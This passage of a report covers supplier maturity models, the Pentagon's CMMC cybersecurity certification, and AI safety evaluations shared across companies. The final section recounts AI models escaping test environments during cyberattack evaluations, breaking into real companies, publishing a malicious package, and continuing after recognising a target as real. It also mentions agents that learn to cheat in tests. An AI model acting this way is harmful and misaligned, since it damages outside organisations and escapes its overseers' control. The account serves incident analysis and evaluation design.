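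Selection is a bigger problem. All 13 organisations had had good experiences with the CMM, and the data came from their successful divisions and projects. If 100 companies tried the CMM and 50 of them gained nothing and gave up, a study like this would include almost none of those 50. Herbsleb and colleagues acknowledged this and presented their figures as a sign of what is possible in favourable conditions. *After the Appraisal*, a survey of a much broader group of software organisations, also linked maturity to better quality and punctuality. That partly answers the objection, although people who have worked hard to reach a higher level may overstate its effects.

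Another way round the problem is to follow a single company as it improves. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, studied 30 software products from one large IT company. They found that products made at higher maturity levels were of better quality. The extra procedures took work, but having fewer defects to repair saved more, so on balance the company finished sooner and with less labour.

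*The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998), an earlier conference paper by the same researchers, also covers 30 products, which one division developed over 12 years. After allowing for a product's size and the vagueness of its requirements, a 1 per cent improvement in quality was associated with 0.45 per cent less development time and 0.61 per cent less effort. Each round of process improvement raised quality by less than the one before, so a partner at Level 1 probably has more to gain than one at Level 4.

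Studying one company avoids comparing enthusiasts with everyone else, but a company's more mature products tend to be its later ones. By then its programmers also knew the system better and probably had better tools, and the statistics can't fully separate those advantages from the effect of the CMM. Clark (2000), in *Quantifying the effects of process improvement on effort*, tried to isolate the effect of maturity in 161 projects and concluded that moving up one level can cut effort by 4 to 11 per cent. That is a worthwhile saving, but much smaller than the early adopters' figures suggest.

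For safety, the severity of defects matters more than their number. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011), in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, examined 7,545 defects that one company and its customer recorded over 20 years, as the company climbed from Level 1 to Level 5. About 58 per cent of the defects found during development were severe, meaning they crashed the system or disabled an important function. On an average project, each step up the scale lowered such a defect's chance of being severe by roughly 2.7 percentage points. The benefit was larger for big or complicated software and smaller where the customer's requirements were vague. The same paper describes a less encouraging result at Hewlett-Packard, whose improvement programme cut defect density sixfold in nine years but critical and serious defects only 2.5-fold, so the remaining defects were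 worse on average.

### James Bach's criticism and the reply

James Bach, a software process specialist who had worked at Apple and Borland, argued in *The Immaturity of CMM* (Bach, 1994) that the CMM confused documented procedure with ability. He wrote that solving software problems takes judgement, and that nobody has written a procedure that lets a mediocre person play consistently good chess. Skilled teams often have effective processes that they never write down. Borland reviewed its finished projects to learn from its mistakes, a practice much like Level 5's defect prevention, yet Bach expected the company to rate at Level 1. He also put Microsoft and Apple at that level. IBM, which reportedly scored well, had badly mishandled a large air traffic control project.

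Bach also complained of "level envy", in which a company tries to improve its rating instead of its work. He thought the success stories might show only that people do better when they work together on almost anything.

Curtis, who co-wrote the CMM, replied that the model deals with how talented people coordinate and was never meant to replace them. A company that depends on a few heroes can repeat a success only by assigning the same heroes again. Most of the personal computer software companies of the early 1980s had disappeared, and the survivors were notorious for missing deadlines and shipping defects. Curtis agreed that there was no controlled experiment, and said few shareholders would want their company in the control group. He also conceded that many companies treated a higher maturity level as the goal. Executives had announced "Level 5 by 1995!", and under such pressure staff gave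 assessors rehearsed answers instead of discussing real problems.

Curtis pointed out that IBM officials blamed the air traffic control failure on skipping many of their standard processes to meet the customer's unrealistic schedule. This is a fair defence of the processes, but it makes the rating less reassuring to customers, who want to know whether a supplier will follow its good processes on their project when time is short. BP and Transocean also had better procedures than the ones they used at Macondo.

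The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. In a 1999 postscript, Bach called the CMM "useful and benign" as a list of issues to work through, and objected mainly to treating it as a philosophy. Bamberger (1997), who applied the CMM, described ignoring its levels and ratings. The list of practices does seem more useful than the final rating.

Many companies never got a CMMI rating. Staples, Niazi and colleagues (2007), in *An exploratory study of why organizations do not adopt CMMI*, examined two months of sales records from an Australian firm that sold CMMI appraisals and improvement services. Potential customers most often said that they were too small, that the services cost too much, that they had no time, or that they already used another method. Some may have said this to end a sales call politely. But *Ignoring "Best Practice"*, a study of small Irish software companies, also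 found that cost was the main obstacle. From 2002 to 2006, Ireland had fewer than ten CMMI appraisals among more than 900 software companies. A buyer who required a rating there would have excluded nearly every company, including any good developers that had never paid for an appraisal.

### What the AI scales score

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, released its AI Maturity Assessment in August 2025, building on its older maturity model for secure software. Cyber Compliance Watch's *OWASP AIMA* lists eight domains: responsible AI, governance, data management, privacy, design, implementation, verification and operations. Each domain has three levels, from improvised practices to continuously improved ones. Security Careers Help's *Building Trustworthy AI* explains that in the lighter version of the assessment, assessors answer yes/no questions about a company's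 activities, much as the Air Force's teams did in 1987. According to Centraleyes' *OWASP AIMA*, this is a self-assessment and no one issues a certificate. A score that a supplier sends to a customer is therefore the supplier's own attestation.

Other scales start from the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that groups the work under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. The framework itself does not rank companies. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024) builds a maturity model on it, intended to get more companies to put their ethical principles into practice. A newer scale for AI agents combines the NIST framework with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and has five levels across twelve areas of governance. *The CASE Framework* (2026) points out that models of this kind measure whether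 governance activities exist and how widely a company has adopted them, but not whether those activities suit the ways a particular kind of agent fails.

The SEI and the consulting firm Accenture launched an AI Adoption Maturity Model on 8 June 2026. It measures readiness in areas such as strategy, workforce, governance, data and operations, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Accenture, Carnegie Mellon Launch AI Adoption Maturity Model*. Its main purpose is commercial. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU's Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework to Help Organizations* presents it as a way to get predictable value from AI, at a time when 95 per cent of companies report little or no return. Risk is part of the governance score, but a company could presumably raise its scores in other areas by training its staff or tidying its data, without making any model safer.

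In May 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a security scale with twelve categories and five levels modelled on the CMM's. The alliance's *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* says that the scale covers the AI a company uses internally, so it would suit a hospital better than the developer of the hospital's model. The training company SANS has a scale with three parts, Protect, Utilize and Govern, and caps the overall stage at one above the lowest part. A company with scores of 5, 5 and 2 therefore gets at most a 3, whereas an average would give it a 4. For tasks such as guarding a shared dataset, where the worst performer matters most, this cap is a clear improvement on the averaging used in 1987.

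### Little testing against real incidents

Accenture describes its maturity model as "research-validated", and the Cloud Security Alliance received more than 600 comments on the draft of its model. Comments can improve a model's wording, but they can't show whether companies with high scores have fewer accidents. Published tests of AI maturity models have relied heavily on simulation. For example, the only evidence that higher levels of the agent maturity model in *The CASE Framework* bring fewer incidents comes from simulations.

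*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) shows that such a test may prove little. Its authors simulated small, medium and large healthcare organisations 1,000 times under different governance systems. Organisations using the authors' own system reached Level 2 in 18.5 to 21.1 per cent of runs. Those using two simpler systems never reached it, because each system lacked something that Level 2 requires, such as a log of the tools that agents use. The authors conclude that their scale can distinguish between the systems, but they had built that result into the simulation.

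*Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation. Its authors chose the model's parameters themselves and call the model "parameterized rather than empirical". *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) used interviews instead, but on one of its measures no interviewee placed their organisation at Level 4 or 5. The authors based those levels on what interviewees said was needed, so no one has yet seen whether an organisation can work that way.

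*AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026) proposes a maturity model based on real failures in government. It sorts the failures by cause and derives from each cause something the model should check. For instance, because some agencies bought AI without proper procurement rules, the model should check whether agencies assess vendors and risks before deployment. Basing the checks on real failures makes them more relevant, but the model still needs testing on later failures.

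To test a maturity model properly, researchers would score a few hundred AI suppliers, wait two years, and compare the incidents at each level, adjusting for company size and type of work. Even then, mature companies might appear to have more incidents because they look for and record them, so the researchers would need to use incidents discovered by outsiders or results from the same independent tests on every supplier's product.

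### Using levels between unequal partners

When partners each do only part of the work, it makes more sense to set a target level for each task than to rely on an overall rating. In the transcription project, the health service could require every company that holds recordings to reach Level 3 in protecting them. It could ask the app developer for Level 3 in handling failed tests but accept Level 2 from a small data supplier, and it would not need to rate that supplier on deployment. CMMI already allows appraisers to rate areas of practice separately.

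A partner below its target needs time to improve. Humphrey and colleagues recommended writing a contractor's improvement plans into the contract when those plans mattered to the purchase. For AI, the plan might give the data supplier six months to start recording every failed check, name someone to resolve each one, and show its partners three months of records. Until then, the supplier could receive only recordings with the patients' names removed. The records are better evidence than the supplier's announcement that it has reached Level 2, and the temporary limit protects patients if the supplier falls behind schedule.

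Deadlines for reaching a level have to be realistic. The healthcare simulation describes Level 2 as a realistic but challenging target for six months, but a real company can take much longer. The Phoenix site of the computer company Bull HN needed about two years to get from Level 1 to Level 2, with a dedicated team and around 67 hours of training per person each year. The company in Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter's study rose from Level 1 to Level 3 during its first 12 years, but slipped back to Level 2 in the thirteenth. Those companies were changing nearly everything they did, so a small supplier working on one task should be quicker. But if a large partner demands that a supplier rise two levels in a few months, the supplier will probably write new documents without changing how it works.

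Even a supplier that has honestly reached Level 5 may produce an unsafe model. Curtis defines an organisation's capability as the range of results it ordinarily gets. Better control narrows that range and, if the company measures the right things, moves it in the right direction. A developer with excellent records, trained reviewers and accurate forecasts of software crashes could release its agents on schedule, with very few crashes, and still release agents that cheat because it never tested for cheating.

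The 1987 method was based on the assumption that software quality depends largely on the quality of the process behind it. That assumption is weaker for a language model, whose behaviour comes partly from training data and is hard to trace to any one decision. Requirements such as "refuse dangerous requests" are also vague, and Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter found that mature processes helped least when requirements were vague. A customer could not have told from a single rating for Google which of its models would cheat most in Gray Swan's tests. A customer can reasonably use a supplier's maturity level to judge whether the supplier will run the agreed tests on every new version, but the customer still has to look at the results.

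## Cybersecurity certification in the US defence supply chain

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's scheme for checking that suppliers protect the government information they hold. It has three levels, each with its own security controls, and applies to subcontractors at every tier. When the Pentagon issued the rules in 2024, it estimated that about 221,000 companies, from aircraft makers to five-person workshops, would have to meet one of the levels. CMMC is probably the fullest attempt so far to set graded requirements for suppliers of very unequal ability. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the part that relied on outside assessors, four months before most contractors with sensitive information would have begun to need an outside assessment.

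The first version, in 2020, had five levels and scored a company's processes, much as the CMM did. A revision in 2021 dropped two levels and the process scores. It kept only controls that a company either has or lacks, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

### Suppliers that graded themselves

Since the end of 2017, Pentagon contracts have required companies that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI) to implement 110 controls from NIST publication SP 800-171. Law or policy protects CUI, such as technical drawings, even though it is not secret. For the first few years, companies declared compliance just by signing the contract, and nobody routinely checked.

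The Pentagon's inspector general audited a handful of contractors in 2019 and found that they did not apply the security controls consistently. Some lacked multi-factor authentication, allowed weak passwords or left known flaws unrepaired. In 2023 the inspector general reported finding similar weaknesses in five audits since 2018. The auditors did not pick companies at random, so their findings don't give a failure rate for the whole industry. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, still thought the record bad enough to call in-person, independent audits "a fundamental necessity".

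In late 2020 the Pentagon began requiring contractors to score themselves against the 110 controls and post the result in a government database. It set no minimum score, so a company with a very low score could still win a contract.

Some companies posted good scores they had not earned. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself 104 out of 110 in January 2021. In July 2022 its own consultant put the true score at −142. MORSECORP did not correct the database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case. Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000 over a score of 98, which the Justice Department said was for a computer environment that did not exist.

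Prosecutors pick the worst cases, so errors this large are presumably unusual. But MORSECORP's case is informative because two parties scored the company by the same method and their scores differed by 246 points. The scores were eighteen months apart, but security rarely gets that much worse in that time. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two recent surveys that suggest contractors are still overconfident, although the firms behind the surveys, Kiteworks and CyberSheath, sell compliance products and services.

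### Three levels and who assesses them

Under the 2024 federal rule *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (Federal Register, 2024), contracting officers may not award a contract, extend it or exercise an option unless the company has passed a CMMC assessment at the required level. A senior company official must also affirm every year that the company still complies.

The certification level depends on the information a company handles. Federal contract information, the less sensitive kind, covers most non-public material a contractor receives from or produces for the government, such as a delivery schedule.

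| Level | Information | Controls | Assessor under the full scheme | During the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company itself, every year | Unchanged |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The company itself or an outside assessor, every three years | Self-assessment only |
| 3 | CUI that needs protection from the most capable attackers | The same 110, plus 24 | Government assessors, every three years, after an outside assessor has certified Level 2 | Suspended |

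Level 2 assessments use the same controls and scoring whoever does them. The outside assessor, an authorised private firm that the company hires, examines evidence for each control and rejects drafts and unofficial policies. However, the company can produce more evidence for ten business days after the active assessment ends. It must keep the evidence for six years and record a digital fingerprint of each file so that later changes can be detected. Government assessors may reinspect, and their findings override the certificate.

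The certificate covers particular systems, not the whole company. eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the government's online edition of the rule, excludes from the assessment any computers on a network separate from the protected information. A small firm can therefore save money by keeping all its controlled unclassified information on one sealed-off network. But an AI developer could do the same and train its models on other machines, in which case the buyer could learn nothing about the security of the training from a Level 2 certificate.

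Level 2 also has no control specifically for supply-chain risk, while Level 3 has two, which require a company to plan for such risks and respond to them. A data supplier at Level 2 would need protection against malicious code, which might have helped against the poisoned version of LiteLLM. But the supplier could pass without any plan for the free libraries its software relies on.

### How the score works

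A company starts with 110 points and loses some for each missing control. Under eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, it loses five points if the gap could let an attacker seriously exploit the network or steal CUI, three if the gap's effect is specific and confined, and one if the effect is limited or indirect. The rule lists 42 five-point controls, 14 three-point controls and 51 one-point controls. For multi-factor authentication and encryption, the deduction is three or five points each, depending on how much the company has implemented. The remaining control is a written plan describing the company's systems and how it protects them, and nobody can complete an assessment without one. A company with only that plan would score −203.

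Suppose a data supplier has no process for repairing software flaws, which costs five points. It does not screen staff or assess its risks regularly, at three points each. It also lacks four one-point controls: screens that lock themselves, a limit on failed logins, rules for complex passwords, and a privacy notice at login. Its score is

110 − 5 − (2 × 3) − (4 × 1) = 95

A company with gaps can get conditional status, which lets it win contracts while it fixes them, if it scores at least 88 points, or 80 per cent of the maximum. The supplier scores well above 88 but still fails, because a company may normally defer only controls worth one point. The one exception is encrypting CUI with a product that lacks federal validation, which loses a company three points but can be fixed later.

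The written plan and five low-weight controls must also be in place from the start. These controls cover connections to outside systems, publicly posted information, visitors and physical access.

| Gaps | Score | Conditional status |
|---|---|---|
| One five-point, two three-point and four one-point controls | 95 | No |
| Unvalidated encryption and four deferrable one-point controls | 103 | Yes |
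| 20 deferrable one-point controls | 90 | Yes |
| 23 deferrable one-point controls | 87 | No |

A company with 90 points can pass while one with 95 fails, because 63 of the 110 controls can't be deferred and encryption can be deferred only partially. This is a better design than the Air Force's 1987 pass mark, which a contractor could reach without making its subcontractors follow a disciplined process. A single weak control can expose a secret, so it makes sense that points for easy controls can't make up for missing a hard one.

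Conditional status lasts 180 days. Within that time, an outside assessor must confirm that the company has closed every gap, or the company must confirm this itself if it did the original assessment. If the company misses the deadline, its status expires and it cannot win further contracts at that level until it passes again.

A company can get a perfect score with some controls not fully in place. A control counts as met if the company can show progress on repairing a temporary fault, or if it has described a lasting exception in its plan. A lasting exception is reasonable for a factory machine that cannot run modern software. However, a company that assesses itself decides which of its own faults are temporary.

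### The level a subcontractor needs

Section 170.23 of the rule extends CMMC requirements from the prime contractor to subcontractors, and the level each subcontractor needs depends on the information it will handle.

| Subcontractor handles | Prime's required level | Subcontractor's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of information | Any | None |
| Only federal contract information | Any | Level 1, self-assessed |
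| CUI | Level 2, self-assessed | Level 2, self-assessed |
| CUI | Level 2, outside assessor | Level 2, outside assessor |
| CUI | Level 3 | Level 2, outside assessor |

Suppose an Army hospital buys the transcription app, treats its patients' recordings as CUI, and requires Level 2 with an outside assessor. A firm that the app developer hires to correct transcripts hears the recordings, so it needs the same certification. A firm that teaches the hospital's staff to use the app sees only a timetable and needs Level 1. The maintainers of LiteLLM see neither the recordings nor the timetable, so they don't need certification. If everyone had to follow the strictest partner's process, the training firm would have to implement 110 controls even though it handles only a timetable.

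The rule is less convincing when the prime contractor is at Level 3. Its subcontractor may hold some of the same drawings with 24 fewer security controls, unless the Pentagon gives specific instructions for that contract. A spy who can choose between the two will presumably target the subcontractor. Applying the strictest process to everyone who holds the drawings would close that gap, but a small team of government assessors would have to assess many more companies.

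CMMC deals better than GSA's AI clause with the fact that subcontractors have no contract with the government. Under the contract rule (Federal Register, 2025), a subcontractor must enter its own self-assessment results and affirmations in the government database. If they are false, the government can pursue the subcontractor directly for fraud. However, the prime contractor cannot look up its subcontractors' entries and has to ask them for proof.

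All this depends on someone labelling the information correctly. At a congressional hearing on 18 November, covered in MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, witnesses said inconsistent marking leads companies to secure whole packages of data when only a small part needs protection. Customers tell Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision manufacturer in Georgia, to share only what subcontractors need for specialised work such as heat treatment. But Giddens said nobody can cut up an engineering drawing without losing details that matter for making the part.

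Poor marking therefore pushes a system based on information towards the strictest-partner rule. The boundary may be even harder to draw with AI, because a model fine-tuned on protected recordings can memorise parts of them. A company that receives only the model may then hold some of the information too. The CMMC rule has no test for when a model trained on CUI counts as CUI.

### What stopped on 13 July 2026

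The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC in four yearly phases. Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. Phase 2, due on 10 November 2026, would usually have required an outside assessment for contracts involving CUI.

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended Phase 2 and all later phases. Contracting officers had to remove requirements for outside and government certification from open tenders. Contractors remain bound by these requirements in existing contracts until the next option period or routine amendment removes them. According to its own page, the department allows only self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 during the pause, which contradicts Holland & Knight's view that it could still require an outside assessment at its discretion under Phase 1. An acquisition memo of 3 September confirmed the pause.

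Companies with CUI must still implement the 110 controls, post their scores, affirm compliance each year and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The Pentagon says it will also carry out "select government-led assessments", but a company no longer needs to pass an outside assessment to win a contract.

A reform task force had 60 days to review the programme. It asked industry seven questions, including which controls best protect CUI in practice and whether self-assessments improve security at all. It received more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages. According to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), more than half of the respondents supported the pause. Companies that expected to pay for assessments had the most reason to respond, so this is weak evidence of what contractors in general think.

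Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October. At the November hearing, Lyndon Lattie, who runs the five-person company SmartCert, testified that the task force had found clearer marking of CUI to be the most promising way to reduce the number of companies that bear the cost. This would not weaken any control, and the government would have to act first, because it creates much of the information and often marks it badly.

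At the start of December 2026 the programme remains paused in Phase 1, with no date for Phase 2. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that, in a summer survey by Redspin, 78.2 per cent of respondents were still working towards certification or already had a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor. Redspin sells such assessments, so its respondents may be keener on certification than most contractors. Among prime contractors, 23.3 per cent were relaxing their demands on subcontractors and 39.5 per cent were undecided. A subcontractor may therefore still need an outside certificate because its customer wants one, even though the Pentagon does not.

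### The case for the pause and the case against it

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, argued that high costs, a severe shortage of assessors and complicated timetables were driving small companies out of defence work and "freezing critical suppliers out of the market", according to MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms*. Losing a careful small supplier harms security as well as production, because the Pentagon may have to replace it with a worse one.

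In May 2026 the CMMC programme had only around 100 third-party assessors and needed thousands, according to experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026). The Pentagon had estimated in 2024 that about 76,600 companies would eventually need an outside assessment at Level 2. If 100 assessors split this work evenly over three years, each would have to complete about 255 assessments a year, or one every working day. The phased rollout would have spread the demand, and new assessors would have joined, but companies would probably still have faced long queues and high fees.

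Davies also wanted the programme to rely less on assessments made at a single point in time. A company can pass in January and switch off a control in February, and no outside assessor has to check again for three years. Continuous automated checks would catch some of these lapses. Self-assessment would not solve the problem, because Level 2 self-assessments follow the same three-year cycle.

The strongest reason to object is the record of self-assessment before CMMC. The Pentagon introduced outside assessors because companies had claimed controls that they did not have, and the pause means it must trust such claims again. The Pentagon does have better legal tools than in 2017, since a named executive now signs for a company's claims each year. Under the False Claims Act, a company that makes a false claim for payment, even through reckless disregard for the truth, can owe triple damages,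 and employees who report it can receive a share of the money recovered. Holland & Knight expects the pause to increase contractors' legal risk, because no outside assessor will have confirmed what the executive signs.

The threat of False Claims Act penalties works slowly. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with the aerospace contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) lists allegations including missing security plans, inaccurate self-assessments, and technical documents stored with a cloud provider whose security the companies had not checked. The alleged failures began in January 2018, nearly nine years before the settlement, whereas an outside assessor would have asked for the security plan at the start of an assessment. The government did not allege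 any particular breach, so the case shows that a company can pay heavily for poor controls alone.

Outside assessment also has a weakness, because the company chooses and pays the assessor. The rules limit conflicts of interest, but an assessor who fails too many customers may still lose business. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem in pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For another group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. CMMC assessors have much the same incentive as the auditors whom factories chose and paid, and the Pentagon could adopt these changes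 when it redesigns the programme.

The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, told the task force that it would welcome less duplicate paperwork and more consistent interpretation of the rules. It has an obvious interest in keeping outside assessment, as do the assessment firms. Those firms had hired and trained staff for work that has now shrunk, and they may no longer be available if the Pentagon restarts Phase 2.

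The shortage of assessors justified some delay, but probably not a halt for everyone. The Pentagon could have kept outside assessment for companies with the most sensitive CUI and let the rest wait until there were more assessors. Nobody has published a comparison of breach rates at self-assessed and independently certified companies, and one would be hard to interpret because careful companies tend to get certified first. But the Pentagon could use the pause to check self-assessments by choosing companies at random for its government-led assessments and comparing the results with the scores those companies had posted. A few hundred such checks would show how much the average contractor exaggerates its score, and whether small companies do so more than large ones.

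### Section 1513 and the security of AI suppliers

CMMC protects the government's information, so it has little effect on an AI company that receives none. Congress tried to fill that gap in section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. The section requires the Pentagon to develop a cybersecurity and physical security framework for the AI it acquires, and to apply the framework to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host such systems for it.

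Unlike CMMC, the framework covers assets such as a system's source code, its weights, and the data and methods used to make it, even when they are not CUI. It must address risks such as disloyal employees, poisoned training data, tampering and theft. Security requirements are to be stricter where theft or tampering would do more harm to the country, so the developer of a frontier model should face stricter requirements than the maker of a tool that sorts invoices. If a data supplier such as Mercor has no contract with the Pentagon, the framework would affect it only through its customers.

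Congress told the Pentagon to draw on NIST's security publications and to build the framework as an extension of existing ones such as CMMC. A company that already meets CMMC Level 2 could then add a set of AI controls instead of starting again. But the AI controls may have the same problems as CMMC, including a shortage of assessors, and few assessors will know how to check whether anyone has tampered with a model's weights.

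The law also requires the Pentagon to weigh the security benefit of its requirements against the harm from slowing the development and use of AI. If a control delays a system by a month and cuts the chance of theft from 4 per cent to 2 per cent, for example, it passes this test only if a theft would do at least fifty times as much harm as the delay. Suppliers can estimate the harm from a delay quite well, but the harm from a stolen model is mostly guesswork, and much of it would fall on people other than the supplier. Officials who rely on suppliers' figures will therefore tend to set the requirements too low.

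There is little visible progress on the framework. The Pentagon owed Congress a status report by 16 June 2026, and less than four weeks after that deadline it suspended the later phases of CMMC, the programme named in the law. As of that June, the CMMC rule still contained only the general security controls. None of the task force's seven questions to industry mentioned AI, and the department's page on the paused programme lists no AI requirements. Until the Pentagon writes the framework into its procurement rules or contracts, AI suppliers have no new duties under section 1513.

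The framework would cover security, not how a model behaves. The two overlap when an attacker changes a model's behaviour by poisoning its data, and good access controls could also limit the damage from a misbehaving agent. But a security check would not reveal an agent that had learned to cheat in training, so the Pentagon or someone it trusts would have to test for that separately.

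## Safety evaluations that depend on more than one company

An AI developer that wants an outside check on a model's behaviour usually gives an evaluator early access to the model. The evaluator is then another supplier, with its own computers and deadlines, and it can make its own mistakes. In the summer of 2026 several of the largest developers discovered that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests involving one such evaluator, Irregular.

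### Four developers and one evaluator

Irregular is a Tel Aviv start-up that measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI listed it as an outside tester, under its old name, Pattern Labs, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Many of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. For these tests, developers switch off some of their usual safeguards to learn what the model could do for an attacker who got around them.

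Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude had reached the internet from Irregular's environment and attacked real systems. Anthropic groups the six runs into three incidents:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the same company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
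- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran.
- In one run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one of them.

Meta and OpenAI reported similar break-ins during tests with Irregular. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, and that Irregular confirmed the same set of security issues was the cause. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was a different failure. The models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

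### Prompts that contradicted the network

Anthropic told Claude in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. OpenAI's models were also told they had no internet access, according to OpenAI (2026). But the test machines were online, and in one scenario the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company's engineers normally check for such overlaps but missed this one because the site was little known. The instructions gave the target's internal addresses, and the model kept to them in the vast majority of runs, but in a handful it attacked the real site instead.

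The two companies explain the open connection slightly differently. Anthropic calls it a misconfiguration in one place and a misunderstanding with its partner in another. Irregular says it provided internet access unintentionally, but adds that some realistic tests need controlled access because real attackers use the internet. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had never fully agreed on procedures for tests that typically ran with internet access.

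If that person is right, each company could have checked its own work and found nothing wrong. Irregular would have confirmed that the machines were online, as they usually were for this kind of test, and Anthropic would have confirmed that its prompt said "no internet", as it intended. Only someone who compared the prompt with the network settings would have found the contradiction.

The accounts also differ on how far the problem extended. Irregular traces it to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios. The unlucky name can't explain all three incidents, so the open connection was probably the more important fault.

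Anthropic says either company could have tested every route to the internet beforehand, watched the logs during the runs, or read more of the transcripts and network records afterwards. Reading a few transcripts would probably not have been enough. With six bad runs in 141,006, a reviewer who read a random 1 per cent would have had about a 6 per cent chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.99⁶), and a reviewer who read 10 per cent would have had about a 47 per cent chance. A single attempt to reach an outside website before the tests began would have exposed the open connection.

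The companies described responsibility differently. Anthropic said many factors had contributed but that it would plan its repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta's spokesman blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". OpenAI also pointed to the test environment, but promised to review its own approach to outside testing. A Google vice-president referred to changes Irregular had made to its processes. Irregular acknowledged human error over the name and said it would agree on each test's setup with customers more clearly.

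Anthropic's approach is the most useful for preventing a repeat, because a developer that blames its supplier has less reason to check the next supplier's network. The approach doesn't settle who should compensate the organisations whose systems the models entered.

The contradiction also made the tests harder to interpret. Opus 4.7 carried on after its written reasoning had recognised the target as real, while the research model stopped. Google did not regard its incidents as misalignment because Gemini stopped too, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. In July Anthropic considered its own incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. By the end of August it also faulted the models for explaining away evidence that the internet was real and for being willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. But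 the false prompt had encouraged the models to explain away that evidence, so the original runs alone cannot show how they would have behaved with accurate instructions.

### How one error reached every client

The four developers have very different safety records, and the Future of Life Institute grades Anthropic well above Meta in its index. Yet one evaluator's error affected both, because neither company's internal process covered the evaluator's network well enough. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its hardening work that spring had missed evaluations, especially outside evaluations.

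Sharing an evaluator makes errors less frequent, but each error affects every developer that shares it. Suppose, for illustration, that any evaluator has a 5 per cent chance of making a serious setup error in a given year, and that the error affects all its clients. If four developers each use a different evaluator, the chance that at least one developer is affected is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent, and the chance that all four are affected is one in 160,000. If they share one evaluator, both chances are 5 per cent. The average number of affected developers is 0.2 a year in either case.

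Whether that is a good trade depends on the type of error. A break-in usually leaves traces, and a shared evaluator that learns of one can search its other clients' runs for the same fault. Irregular did this after Anthropic's review, which is how Meta found out. An error that makes a model look safer than it is would be harder to notice. If a test asked models to attack a server that happened to be switched off, all four developers would get a reassuring result. A regulator might take their agreement as confirmation, even though all four results came from the same mistake, much as a shared scanning tool made three firms miss the same flaw.

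Developers have good reasons to share an evaluator, because few companies can build realistic cyberattack exercises and a common test makes models easier to compare. A sensible compromise would be to keep the main evaluator and have a second one repeat a small part of the work on computers it has set up independently. For the most dangerous abilities, the second evaluator should also write some of its own tasks, since a copy of a faulty exercise would reproduce the fault.

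### What evaluators and developers now propose

Irregular's first remedy is a clearer process for documenting each test's setup, assumptions and parameters with the customer. OpenAI's planned review covers similar topics, including who can approve internet access or weaker safeguards, how to handle passwords, and when to stop a run. Such a document would be a small interface agreement. For the summer's tests, one line would have been enough: "Internet access: off. Irregular tests the connection and Anthropic confirms the result before the first run."

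Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices. By default, the test environment's only outside connection should be to the model, and the evaluator should verify this before every evaluation. The evaluator should also have the model try to escape from the environment, under close human supervision, to find weaknesses before the real test starts. It should also confirm that the task is solvable, because an agent whose target is offline tends to look for another way to finish.

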